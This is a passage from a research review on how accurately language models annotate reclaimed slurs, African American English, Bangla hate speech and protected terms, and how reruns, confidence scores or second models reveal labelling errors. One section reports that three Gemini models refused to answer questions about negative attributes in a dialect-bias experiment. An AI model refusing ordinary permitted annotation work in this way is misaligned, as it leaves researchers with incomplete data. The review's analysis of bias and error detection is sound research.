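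The systems generally did best on the b-word. Kappa for the f-word was positive for some model families and negative for others. Kappa for the n-word was negative for nearly every system, and the highest score was 0.04, from Llama 3.1. Models built for moderation were not consistently better or worse than the others. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, the model it is based on, but WildGuard had the lowest accuracy of any system, at 37%.

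WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, but this result looks worse than it is, because its developers designed it mainly to judge requests to chatbots rather than tweets. Chance and Chang also convert the labels crudely, treating every post that isn't reclaimed as derogatory, although some posts in the corpus use the f-word in its British sense of a cigarette. A model that recognised this meaning would have had no correct label to choose.

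### Do models do worst on language reclaimed by Black people?

Chance and Chang conclude that all the systems fail most on language reclaimed within Black communities. The n-word scores are the lowest, but they are hard to interpret because the labellers agreed no more than they would by chance on whether an n-word post was reclaimed (alpha of about −0.03). A Black person who took the same test would probably also have scored close to zero.

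Overall rates are better evidence because they don't depend on agreement about individual posts. The labellers mostly called the n-word reclaimed, while LlamaGuard 3 flagged a large share of even the reclaimed uses. Chance and colleagues found a similar pattern in Perspective, which gave every post containing the n-word a score of at least 0.40 for attacking someone's identity. They compared each score with the share of labellers who wanted the post reported. For the n-word, the scores were much closer to that share when the author was an outsider (an average gap of 0.14) than when the author was Black (0.42). For the b-word, the gaps were 0.22 for outsiders and 0.18 for in-group authors.

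So these systems probably treat Black people's use of the n-word too harshly, but the evidence doesn't show that they are worse than a person at telling apart posts that contain the word.

### Adding definitions to the prompt

Chance and Chang ran the test again with a longer prompt that defined "reclaimed" as an expression of pride, camaraderie or group identity, and "derogatory" as disparaging. F1 for finding reclaimed uses rose by 0.11 to 0.27 for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma. It fell for Llama 3.1 and WildChat. LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard have fixed policies, so the prompt couldn't change their answers.

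ShieldGemma's score rose because the model became more lenient in general and most of the posts were reclaimed, not because its judgement improved. Chance and Chang added a sentence to its hate speech policy stating that reclaimed language was not a violation. This lowered its estimated probability of a violation by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the reductions were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. The same change could do harm on a collection with more abuse.

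The definitions also changed the reasons models gave. Models given no definitions cited features of the post, such as emoji or a playful tone, while models given definitions repeated words from the prompt, including "identity", "camaraderie" and "pride". The unusual word "reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, became the most distinctive term in the reasons for calling the n-word derogatory. This matters when people check labels by reading a model's explanations, because an explanation that repeats the codebook's wording doesn't show that the model applied it.

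Chance and Chang conclude that definitions changed how models justified their decisions more than they changed the decisions themselves. That seems too strong, because there is no common scale for comparing a change in vocabulary with a change in labels, and a gain of 0.11 to 0.27 in F1 is substantial.

It is also unclear whether the definitions caused the gain. The longer prompt told the model to assume that the author belonged to the community, as the labellers had when they answered the question about reclamation. The shorter prompt didn't mention this assumption, so some of the improvement may come from asking the models the same question as the labellers. A fairer comparison would include the assumption in both prompts and the definitions in only one.

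### Would newer models do better?

GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 all date from 2024 and are old by late 2026. The general-purpose models other than GPT-4o were also small, with seven to nine billion parameters. A current model would very likely recognise more quotations, song lyrics and regional meanings, but the labellers would still disagree with one another.

In the MultiPRIDE competition, systems labelled posts as "reclaimed" or "not reclaimed". The best English system, which combined Claude 4.5 Haiku with a database of reclaimed terms, had an average F1 of 0.64 across the two labels. A small RoBERTa model trained on the labelled posts scored 0.58, and always answering "not reclaimed" would have scored about 0.48. In Italian, the best system that used only the posts scored 0.90. Human agreement was also higher in Italian, with an alpha of 0.60 compared with 0.16 in English.

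Agreement is only part of the explanation. The Italian data also had more reclaimed examples, and a few spellings of one slur appeared only in reclaimed posts, so a system could do well by memorising them. The word "trans" appeared in 456 Italian test examples, only 5 of them reclaimed. Many of the rest are presumably ordinary references to trans people. The label "not reclaimed" therefore doesn't mean that a post is hostile, and a researcher who counted every post with that label as abuse would badly overcount it.

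### Recognising slurs as protected terms

All these results concern how someone uses a slur. No published study appears to measure whether a language model recognises slurs as protected terms and assigns them to the right group. NLPGuard's 400 test words came from toxic comments and probably included some slurs, but the published agreement figures don't separate them from other words.

The closest test is in *SYNTHEVAL* (2024), which put entries from Wikipedia's list of ethnic slurs into 60 harmless sentence templates. Two classifiers missed many of the slurs, with accuracy at or near zero for most of the entries shown. But the list includes "Apple" and "Ann", and a reader couldn't tell that "Ann" was meant as a slur in a sentence about Ann's barking dog. The test also measures only whether a classifier reacts to a word, which it can do without connecting the word to any group.

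Some indirect evidence suggests that models can link common slurs to the groups they target. In the audit by Chance and Chang, the models' reasons mentioned LGBTQ people for the f-word and women for the b-word without any prompting. For the n-word, they mostly referred to unnamed "communities" until the prompt specified an author from the group. GPT-4o can very likely identify the group the n-word targets, so the vague wording probably reflects how the models write about the word more than an inability to link it to a group.

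A researcher could easily test how models label slurs by taking a list of slurs and their neutral counterparts, adding innocent uses of the same words, and asking a model which protected group, if any, each use refers to. Well-known slurs would probably cause few problems. Mistakes are more likely with rare slurs, slurs for small groups, and words that also have innocent meanings, like "Apple". The test should count refusals separately so that a refusal to discuss a slur isn't recorded as the answer "None".

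## Are the labels less reliable for dialects and other languages?

Labels are probably less reliable for dialects and other languages, at least when a model judges whole texts. Models label African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak, more harshly than standard American English with the same meaning. Some models' hate speech labels for Bangla text change when only the wording of the prompt changes. These findings concern judgements about a text or its author, such as whether a message is angry, so they are only indirect evidence about how reliably models label protected terms.

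### The same text in two dialects

The largest test is in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026). It uses 15 short self-introductions and 20 messages expressing frustration or confrontation, each written in both standard English and African American English (AAE) with the same content. The AAE versions contain documented features of the dialect, such as "be" for a repeated action ("she be working late"), "ain't", double negatives and "gon'" for the future. Between January and March 2026, 19 models from nine organisations answered 14 yes/no questions about the introductions, such as whether the author was intelligent or lazy. They also answered two yes/no questions about the messages, one on whether they were toxic and one on whether they were angry. The prompts did not mention race or dialect.

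The gap for each question is the share of "yes" answers for the AAE versions minus the share for the standard ones. A gap of −0.774 means that the models answered "yes" about 77 fewer times per 100 judgements for the AAE versions than for the standard ones.

| Question | Mean gap | "Yes" answers per 100 for AAE | Models with a gap in this direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tone? | −0.774 | 77 fewer | 19 of 19 |
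| Educated speaker? | −0.688 | 69 fewer | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable? | −0.305 | about 30 fewer | 19 of 19 |
| Angry? | +0.153 | 15 more | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic? | +0.091 | 9 more | 18 of 19 |

The gap varied a lot between models. For professional tone, it ranged from −0.145 to −0.988. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick labeled 94% of the standard introductions professional and none of the AAE ones.

With only 15 or 20 pairs of texts, the results for any single model are uncertain. Of the 304 combinations of model and question, 121 were statistically significant, including all 19 for professional tone but only 9 of 19 for anger. The models' agreement on direction is more persuasive, but it is weaker evidence than 19 independent results would be because the models learned from overlapping text.

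Törnberg did not compare the models with human labellers. Many people would also call "ain't" unprofessional, so the largest gaps may reflect a prejudice that models share with people. In that case, checking the labels against human ones would not reveal it. Some of the gap may also come from informality rather than dialect. A casual version in another variety of English would have helped to separate the two.

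The design could have made the measured gaps too large or too small. Each request contained ten texts in a mix of dialects, so a model could have compared them, which might exaggerate the difference. But *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites evidence that AAE made by converting standard English understates the effects of the real dialect.

In another experiment, Törnberg kept the text the same and changed only the author's first name. The gaps were much smaller, and one reversed. Black names raised the share of "hireable" answers by about 3 percentage points, while AAE lowered it by about 30. He suggests that developers may have corrected the bias easiest to notice, since anyone can compare the results for "Lakisha" and "Emily". An audit that only swaps names could therefore miss a large penalty for dialect.

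### The missing answers

About 5% of the expected answers in the dialect experiment are missing, and three Google models account for most of them. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave 75.2% of its expected answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 76.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 80.0%. Törnberg attributes this to the models refusing to answer questions about negative attributes. He dropped the missing answers instead of counting them as "yes" or "no".

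Skipped answers matter more for small gaps than for large ones. Suppose a model skipped a fifth of its answers in each dialect, and every missing answer would have gone against the pattern. Including those answers would shrink a gap of −0.774 to about −0.42, but a toxicity gap of 0.091 could disappear or reverse.

That worst case is unlikely. Each request mixed both dialects, so a refusal probably removed answers for both, and Törnberg found no sign that models refused one dialect more often. More likely, some models almost never answered certain questions. A model that always refused 4 of the 16 questions would have answered 75% of the time, almost exactly the rate for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The averages are fairly reliable because 11 of the 19 models answered everything, but the results for individual Gemini models on negative questions are less reliable.

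### Naming the dialect in the prompt

Hate speech labels show the same pattern. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used models including GPT-4 and Llama-3 to label seven hate speech datasets, then trained classifiers on those labels. The classifiers put tweets in African American English (AAE) into categories such as "hate", "offensive" and "abuse" more often than tweets in standard English.

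That difference alone wouldn't prove bias, because the two sets contain different tweets and one could be more abusive. But the classifiers also had a higher false positive rate for AAE. Some of these errors may have come from training the classifiers rather than from the original labels. The result is most relevant to people who plan to train on model labels.

Okpala and Cheng also found that adding information about the dialect to the prompt made the model label AAE tweets negatively more often, even though the added information warns it that some words may have a different meaning or tone.

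People responded in the opposite way in an earlier experiment. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, asked crowdworkers whether tweets could offend anyone. Workers who had no information about the dialect answered "yes" in 42.5% of their ratings of AAE tweets. The figure was 33.1% for a separate group who knew the dialect, and 30.1% when workers knew the author's likely race.

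It isn't clear why people and models responded differently. The crowdworkers were also told to think of dialect as a clue to the author's race, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Mentioning a Black dialect in a prompt about hate speech might make a model treat race as more relevant to its answer, but nobody has shown that this is the cause. Instructions that help human labellers can make a model's labels worse, so researchers should compare the model's labels with and without them.

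Human labels can also be biased. When Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on crowdworkers' labels, it classified 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English (AAE) as offensive, compared with 9% of inoffensive tweets in English associated with white speakers. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a research overview, describes a later finding that labellers with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic. A model that matches such labels could be reproducing their bias.

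### Anger and swear words

Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, avoided this problem by using labellers who speak the dialect. They collected labels for 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of which had many features of African American English (AAE). Only Black labellers fluent in AAE set the reference labels for that half, while the whole group of labellers set them for the rest.

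GPT-4o-mini was the most accurate model overall, but it wrongly labeled tweets in African American English (AAE) as angry 2.8 times as often as other tweets. Its average false positive rate for anger was 12%, which implies roughly 20% for AAE tweets and 7% for the others. It also missed joy four times as often in AAE tweets.

The AAE reference labels come from only three people, and a quarter of those tweets had a single labeller. Using different labellers for the two sets of tweets could also create a gap by itself. However, the Black labellers generally found more anger than the others, which should have reduced false positives on the AAE tweets. The real gap may therefore be larger than the published one.

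Swear words seem to explain much of the lower reliability on dialect. Dorn and colleagues measured how strongly each dialect feature was associated with the labels. The models' labels were most strongly associated with "ass" in phrases such as "I divorced his ass", where it works almost like a pronoun, and next with the n-word. The Black labellers' labels were most strongly associated with "done", which marks a completed action in sentences like "she done left already".

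Older classifiers had the same weakness. Sap and colleagues found that Google's Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, replaced the swear words in about 6,000 African American English (AAE) tweets with milder words of similar meaning. Two BERT classifiers then flagged roughly 20% to 30% fewer of the tweets. Four types of AAE grammar had little effect on what the classifiers flagged.

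These results may explain why the toxicity gap in Törnberg's experiment was much smaller than the gap for professional tone. His AAE versions changed grammar and pronunciation spellings but added no swearing. Real AAE posts that contain swearing could produce a larger toxicity gap.

### Recognising AAE grammar

In *Analysis of LLM as a grammatical feature tagger for African American English*, Porwal, Rozet and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini and a small Llama 3 model on a more objective task than judging whether a message sounds professional. The models labeled sentences from interviews with AAE speakers by whether each contained habitual "be" or multiple negation.

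Both language models did worse than simpler tools. For multiple negation, a set of rules that looks for two negative words in the same clause had an F1 of 0.99. For habitual "be", a small model trained on labelled sentences reached 0.92. The language models scored 0.16 to 0.18 lower, according to the paper. Adding examples to the prompt improved their results for habitual "be" but worsened them for multiple negation, possibly because the models copied the examples too closely.

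For protected terms, the types of mistake are more relevant than the scores. The models often reported a feature that wasn't there. They tagged "Because he ain't been back to finish yet" as multiple negation, although it has only one negative, and did the same with a sentence that began "We was", which is a different feature of AAE. Porwal and colleagues suspect that any non-standard form makes a model more likely to report AAE grammar, but they did not have enough evidence to measure this. Llama 3 also missed many real cases of multiple negation.

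### A study that found little difference between groups

The best contrary evidence comes from the testing organisation ETS. In *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT*, Hao, Cui and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort 8,479 chat messages from four-person online teams into five categories, such as asking for information or acknowledging a teammate's idea. The prompt explained each category and gave about ten examples. Two trained people sorted the same messages. The table shows Cohen's kappa across the teams' three tasks.

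| Author's group | Kappa between the two people | Kappa between GPT-4o and the expert |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.653 | 0.678 |
| Black | 0.652 | 0.613 |
| Hispanic | 0.667 | 0.685 |
| Asian | 0.746 | 0.664 |
| Male | 0.647 | 0.654 |
| Female | 0.679 | 0.685 |

Hao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is about as consistent across groups as people are. That is a reasonable summary of the overall results, although the lower figure for Asian participants is of borderline statistical significance.

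The exception is a task in which teams negotiated the plans for a fundraising event. GPT-4o's kappa with the expert was 0.605 for white participants and 0.435 for Black participants, while a second person's kappa with the expert was similar for both groups (0.488 and 0.466). The researchers argue that the gap isn't a bias against Black participants, because GPT-4o agreed with the expert on their messages nearly as well as the second person did. They attribute the gap to GPT-4o doing unusually well on white participants' messages.

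This explanation is correct but doesn't remove the problem. Anyone who used those labels to compare the two groups would have noisier data for Black participants. Human labelling would have largely avoided this difference. The estimate is uncertain, though, because the study had only 35 Black participants, who wrote 253 of the negotiation messages.

### Why the results differ

The effect of dialect on the labels probably depends most on what the model is asked. The categories in the ETS study describe what a message does, and "What did you try?" is a request for information in any dialect. Whether a message sounds professional or toxic depends much more on beliefs about proper English. Törnberg's results support this explanation. With the same models and the same introductions, the gap was −0.774 for professional tone but only −0.061 for whether the author had attended university and −0.058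 for financial responsibility.

The studies also differ in how much dialect their texts contain. Törnberg put AAE features into every test pair, and Dorn and colleagues selected tweets that had many. Hao and colleagues recorded participants' race but did not measure dialect. Many Black Americans don't use AAE, or use it only in some settings, and strangers working on a task together may have typed mostly standard English. The Hao study is therefore good evidence about Black participants in that setting but weak evidence about AAE.

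A detailed rubric may help too. GPT-4o received definitions and about fifty examples, while Törnberg's models received a short yes/no question. No study here tested a model on the same AAE texts with and without a rubric, so the rubric's effect on the dialect gap is unknown. In the anger study, adding three examples to the prompt barely changed overall accuracy.

The studies also measure different things. Kappa doesn't show the direction of disagreements. A model could have the same kappa for two groups while mislabeling some of one group's harmless messages as toxic and some of the other group's toxic messages as harmless. Researchers who check labels by group should therefore report false positives and missed cases as well as agreement.

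### Bangla hate speech

Evidence about other languages also comes mostly from related tasks. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 models on 5,000 online comments, half of them hateful, in Bangla, the main language of Bangladesh. The models chose between "not hateful" and five kinds of harmful content, and the researchers compared the models' answers with the majority vote of three graduate students.

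Accuracy was low. GPT-4o-mini, for example, had an F1 of 0.42 in one condition. Qwen 2.5, with seven billion parameters, did about as well as some much larger models. Most models wrote explanations that closely resembled the human ones, even when their labels were wrong.

The labels could also depend on the identity a model was told to adopt. The researchers had each model label the same comments under different identities. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave different labels in 31% of cases when the identity changed from "journalist" to "not journalist". Qwen 2.5 changed less than 1% of its labels between "female" and "not female". Such changes aren't always mistakes, because people with different backgrounds also disagree about hate speech.

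Rewording the instructions had a similar effect. Hasan and colleagues tried four prompts on comments about gender. The prompts ranged from a single line to detailed instructions with examples. Results from OpenAI's o1 stayed fairly stable, while those from GPT-3.5-Turbo and Mixtral varied much more.

Hasan and colleagues classify none of the models as "human-like", but their standard requires a kappa of at least 0.85, which is higher than the 0.81 between NLPGuard's two experts. The categories also overlap, since a comment can easily be both "offensive" and "harmful". Accuracy improved when the researchers used fewer categories, especially when they removed "offensive".

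The study has no English comparison, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from Bangla. Its models are also old by late 2026, and newer ones have probably improved. Labels don't always get worse outside English, since the MultiPRIDE systems did better in Italian than in English. The type of error can also change with the language. In Hebrew and Korean, models marked too few names.

### What this means for protected terms

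These studies show that dialect changes how a model judges a text, but none of them had a model identify the words that refer to a protected group. A model could wrongly call an AAE message angry and still label every protected term in it correctly.

A model may miss the names that members of a group use for themselves. "Skinfolk" can mean other Black people, and "sista" often means a Black woman. A model that treated "sista" as a misspelling of "sister" might label it as a reference to sex but not race, or only as a word for a relative. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation*, a 2023 study, offers some indirect evidence for this concern. It found that six models did worse with African American English than with standard English when they had to rewrite text or fill in a hidden phrase. Current models very likely recognize common words such as "sista",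 so new and local spellings are a bigger risk.

Open extraction could add another problem, because a model might change dialect words into standard English. The six models in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* favored standard English continuations even when a text began in AAE. If a model similarly returned "sister" where the passage had "sista", an exact search of the passage for "sister" would fail, and the researcher might discard a correct match as an invention.

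The opposite error is to label an ordinary dialect word as racial. "Finna" means "about to" and doesn't refer to any group, but a model might label it as race because many people associate it with Black speakers. NLPGuard's prompt could make this more likely, since it doesn't exclude proxy terms. The closest evidence comes from the grammar study, where "ain't" triggered false tags, although those tags concerned grammar, not race.

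This error could be especially common in audits of toxicity classifiers. If a classifier flags too many AAE comments, NLPGuard's list will contain more dialect words, and the language model that labels the list will have more chances to mislabel them.

As with "headscarf", whether "finna" belongs on the list depends on the purpose. The word matters when looking for indirect discrimination, because a classifier that treats it as a sign of abuse could penalise Black authors who never mention race. A separate label for dialect words would let researchers with other purposes leave them out. Pairs of sentences that differ only in dialect could show whether the model applies the labels consistently.

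Other languages also need their own rules, because a codebook written for English won't cover every case. The Spanish word "profesora" means a female teacher, so a labeller has to know whether a job title with a feminine ending counts as a reference to sex. If it does, a large share of Spanish words for people will be protected terms. Bangla pronouns do not distinguish "he" from "she", so translating an English word list into Bangla loses that distinction.

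## Can repeated runs, confidence scores or a second model find the errors?

Checking labels by hand is slow, so researchers look for automatic signs that a label is wrong. They can run the model several times, ask it for confidence scores, or compare its labels with another model's. All of these checks miss errors, especially those that a model repeats every time or shares with other models. The checks help decide which words a person should look at first, but they can't show that the remaining labels are correct. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as labelling political texts or toxic comments.

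### Running the model again

A language model's output is partly random, so it can label the same word differently in two runs. A word whose label changes is probably a borderline case. At NLPGuard's speed and price, labelling 400 words five times to find these cases would take about 45 minutes and cost about $1.25.

Labels usually change little between runs. In *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), three models sorted German survey answers into categories twice. With a basic prompt, agreement between the two rounds was 0.95 to 1.00, where 1 means identical. A Mistral model gave the same answers both times because the researchers had set its temperature to zero and fixed its random seed. Rerunning a model with those settings can't reveal errors because it reproduces the same labels.

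A model can give the same wrong label on every run. *Prompt Engineering Strategies for LLM-based Qualitative Coding of Psychological Safety* (2026) ran three models ten times each on material from software engineering communities. Each model's kappa varied little between runs (standard deviation 0.017 to 0.038). But human labellers had put 50 items in the category "expressing concerns", and with the same prompt the models found only 32 to 37, a shortfall that rerunning would not have revealed.

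The same can happen with protected terms, since NLPGuard could label "black" as race in every run, whatever the comments meant by it.

On harder questions, consistent answers are often wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 50 answers per question from several OpenAI models. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a graduate-level science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Across all the models and question sets, consistency was only a weak to moderate guide to correctness. Labelling a term such as "deaf" is much easier than answering graduate-level science questions, so the error rate among consistent answers would be lower for most protected terms.

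*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that larger models make fewer of the errors that vary between runs, but at least as many of the errors that stay the same. Repeated runs would therefore catch a smaller share of errors as models get larger.

Taking the most common label from several runs doesn't help much. Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) did this with ten runs per model in *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, and it typically raised F1 by only 0.01 to 0.02.

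### Rewording the prompt

Rewording the prompt can reveal errors that rerunning it can't, because every rerun repeats the same instructions. For example, GPT-3.5-Turbo would probably label "headscarf" as religion every time with NLPGuard's prompt, but might not if the prompt told it to exclude proxy terms.

Researchers disagree about how much prompt wording matters. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring method. They tested seven models with 12 wordings of each prompt. Some standard scoring methods mark a correct answer wrong if it isn't in a fixed form. Under such a method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording. When another model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation of accuracy across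 wordings fell from 0.28 to 0.005.

If one prompt produces "religion" and another produces "religion or belief", a program that compares the exact text will report a change that isn't real.

Average accuracy can stay stable while individual answers change. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 300 questions under all 12 wordings. For 73% of the questions, the answer was either always right or always wrong, but for the other 27%, whether it was right depended on the wording. These changes may not matter when reporting overall accuracy, but anyone building a list of protected terms needs to know which words they affect.

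Larger changes to the prompt can have much larger effects. *Magic Words or Methodical Work?* (McLaren, Cross and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on four political labelling tasks. On the task of judging whether speeches made the effects of climate change seem near or distant, Llama 3.1 had an F1 of 0.57 with a standard prompt, 0.64 with one that encouraged step-by-step reasoning, and 0.23 with one that told it to act as an expert political scientist. Encouraging step-by-step reasoning lowered DeepSeek R1's F1 from 0.71 to 0.47 on a task about economic news. No model or prompt style was best on every task.

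These results are fairly compatible. Hua and colleagues kept the task the same and changed how they phrased it, while McLaren and colleagues also changed the model's role and how it reasoned. The labelling tasks also required more interpretation than most exam questions. Even so, *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found that social science labels changed between prompts with the same meaning, and that majority voting only partly stabilised them.

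A label that changes between prompts is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well each prompt works. If one prompt works as badly as the expert role did for Llama 3.1, many labels will change because of the prompt, not because the words are hard to label. It makes sense to compare only prompts that have done reasonably well on some human-labelled words.

### Letting a person settle the disagreements

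In *Large language models as a substitute for human experts*, Heseltine and Clemm von Hohenberg (2024) had GPT-4 label tweets and news articles from four countries more than once, for example by whether they were political or negative. When the runs disagreed, a human expert chose the label. This method, which they call hybrid coding, produced more accurate labels than GPT-4 alone.

Hybrid coding saves the expert time. If a model labels 400 words twice and changes its answer on 20, the expert reads only those 20. But the expert never sees a word that the model mislabels the same way in both runs. The method should therefore work best when most of the model's errors are uncertain guesses, and worst when they come from a bad definition or a stereotype, which affects every run in the same way.

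### Asking the model how confident it is

Greco and colleagues do not report testing whether low reliability scores from NLPGuard indicate errors. Researchers can use such scores as probabilities only if the model is calibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) defines a calibrated model as one that is correct on about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, and likewise at every other confidence level.

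Suppose a model labels 100 words and gives 60 of the labels a confidence score of 90 and the other 40 a score of 60. If the scores are calibrated, about 54 labels in the first group and 24 in the second will be correct. Now suppose only 42 labels in the first group, or 70%, are correct. A researcher who accepted every label with a score of 90 would expect about 6 errors but get 18.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of words at each confidence level. It is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model. Here the gap is 20 percentage points for 60 words and zero for the other 40, so the error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

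Confidence scores can help reviewers find errors if wrong labels get lower scores than right ones, even if the scores are too high overall. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A model that gives every word a score of 70 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which words to check.

### How well confidence works in practice

In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) asked 19 language models for a confidence score with each label. The table shows results for five of them. Each figure is the median across 15 tasks, such as identifying politeness, misinformation or features of Indian English. None of the tasks involved labelling protected terms.

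| Model | Calibration error | Labels with confidence of at least 90 | Accuracy of those labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 26% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.189 | 74% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 76% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 86% | 64% |

The best models' confidence scores are now fairly accurate, but most of their labels fall below the cut-off and still need checking. With Claude Opus 5, a person would have to check about three quarters of the labels. GPT-5.6 Luna would leave far fewer to check, but more than a third of its confident labels would be wrong. Some models also don't always give a score, and DeepSeek V3.2 gave none for 55% of items.

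Confidence scores that work on one task can fail on another. Ibrahim and Zaki also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible label instead of text. Its calibration error was only 0.063 on Indian English. On a task about empathy in support conversations, its confidence was at least 90% on 78% of the items, but only 38% of those labels were correct. A good result on toxicity or politeness is therefore weak evidence that NLPGuard's scores work for protected terms.

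Earlier and cheaper models did worse on a different kind of task. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, asked eight models to rate texts from 0 to 100 on qualities such as formality, and to estimate the chance that each rating was close to the human one. GPT-5-mini's ratings followed the human ones most closely, but it was bad at estimating its own accuracy, with a calibration error of 0.466.

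With open models, researchers can use the probabilities the model calculates for its possible next words instead of asking the model for a confidence score. For one small Qwen model, this reduced calibration error from 0.459 to 0.180. But none of the 19 services that Ibrahim and Zaki used returned usable probabilities.

Researchers can also use some human-labelled examples to correct the scores. Wang, Deng and Yang cut many calibration errors from above 0.4 to below 0.03 this way. But the most effective corrections mostly moved every score close to the model's average accuracy, which made the scores less useful for separating right labels from wrong ones.

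A confidence cut-off can miss most errors. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) used a cut-off that flagged 15 of 898 toxicity labels. Six of the 15 were errors (precision 0.400), and another 36 errors went unflagged (recall 0.143). The flagged labels were still worth reading, since 40% of them were wrong, compared with about 5% of all labels.

The GitHub researchers got better results by asking about specific sources of difficulty, such as harsh criticism combined with an attempt to resolve the dispute. For protected terms, a prompt could ask whether a word has another common meaning and whether it names a group or only suggests one. The answers might be more useful than a general score, though nobody appears to have tested this.

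Deleting low-confidence labels is riskier than checking them. Wang, Deng and Yang used GPT-5-nano to label sentences from the minutes of the US central bank, then measured how strongly the bank's tone was related to inflation. The estimate was 0.086 with human labels, 0.048 with all the model's labels, and 0.026 with only the labels above 90% confidence. Similarly, if "black" is labelled with low confidence because it is ambiguous and "Muslim" with high confidence, deleting the low-confidence labels would make references to race look rarer than they are.

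### Comparing two models

Comparing two models' labels reveals an error only when one model is right and the other is wrong. Suppose Model A and Model B each label 1,000 words as protected or not, and each makes 100 errors. If their errors are independent, both models will mislabel 10 of the words (10% of 10%). They will disagree on 180 words, 90 where A is wrong and 90 where B is wrong. A person who checks those 180 words will find 90 of A's 100 errors.

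Now suppose the models share 80 of their 100 errors. They will disagree on only 40 words, and checking those will find only 20 of A's errors. The models now agree on 96% of the words instead of 82%, so they look more reliable even though neither is more accurate.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

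share both get wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each have an error rate of 10%, the probability that both are wrong on the same item is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The middle column of the table uses ρ = 0.39, the average correlation between pairs of models that *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured on a different labelling task.

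| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.39 | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words both models get wrong | 10 | 45 | 80 |
| Words on which they disagree | 180 | 110 | 40 |
| Model A's errors exposed | 90 | 55 | 20 |
| Errors left where they agree | 10 of 820 | 45 of 890 | 80 of 960 |

In every column, Model A is wrong on half of the words where the models disagree, compared with one in ten words overall. Disagreements are therefore a good place to look for errors, even when the models make most of the same errors. The columns differ in how many errors remain among the words on which the models agree, and that number is unknown without human labels.

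NLPGuard's results allow a similar calculation for protected terms, with crowdworkers in place of a second model. Checking the 69 words that GPT-3.5-Turbo and the crowdworkers labelled differently would have found 19 of the model's 43 disagreements with Expert 1. The other 24 were among the words that the model and the crowdworkers labelled the same way, where about 8 would be expected if their errors were independent. For Expert 2, the same check would have found 24 of 57 disagreements.

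### How many errors do models share?

Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label for each of the 1,000 sentence pairs was the majority answer from 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. They gave the same label to 319 pairs, and 29 of those labels were wrong. Kohli estimates that the nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones. The sample deliberately included pairs on which people disagreed, so unanimous labels may be more reliable on easier material.

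Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

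Choosing models from different families reduces shared errors only slightly, if at all. Gorbett and colleagues tested this by reading true/false judgements from the internal activity of 15 open models. With one method, the correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share was slightly higher across families than within them. A less accurate second model can also add more shared errors than its different background removes.

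*Too Consistent to Detect* found that the errors one model repeats in every run often differ from those another model repeats. A second model can therefore catch some errors that rerunning the first would miss.

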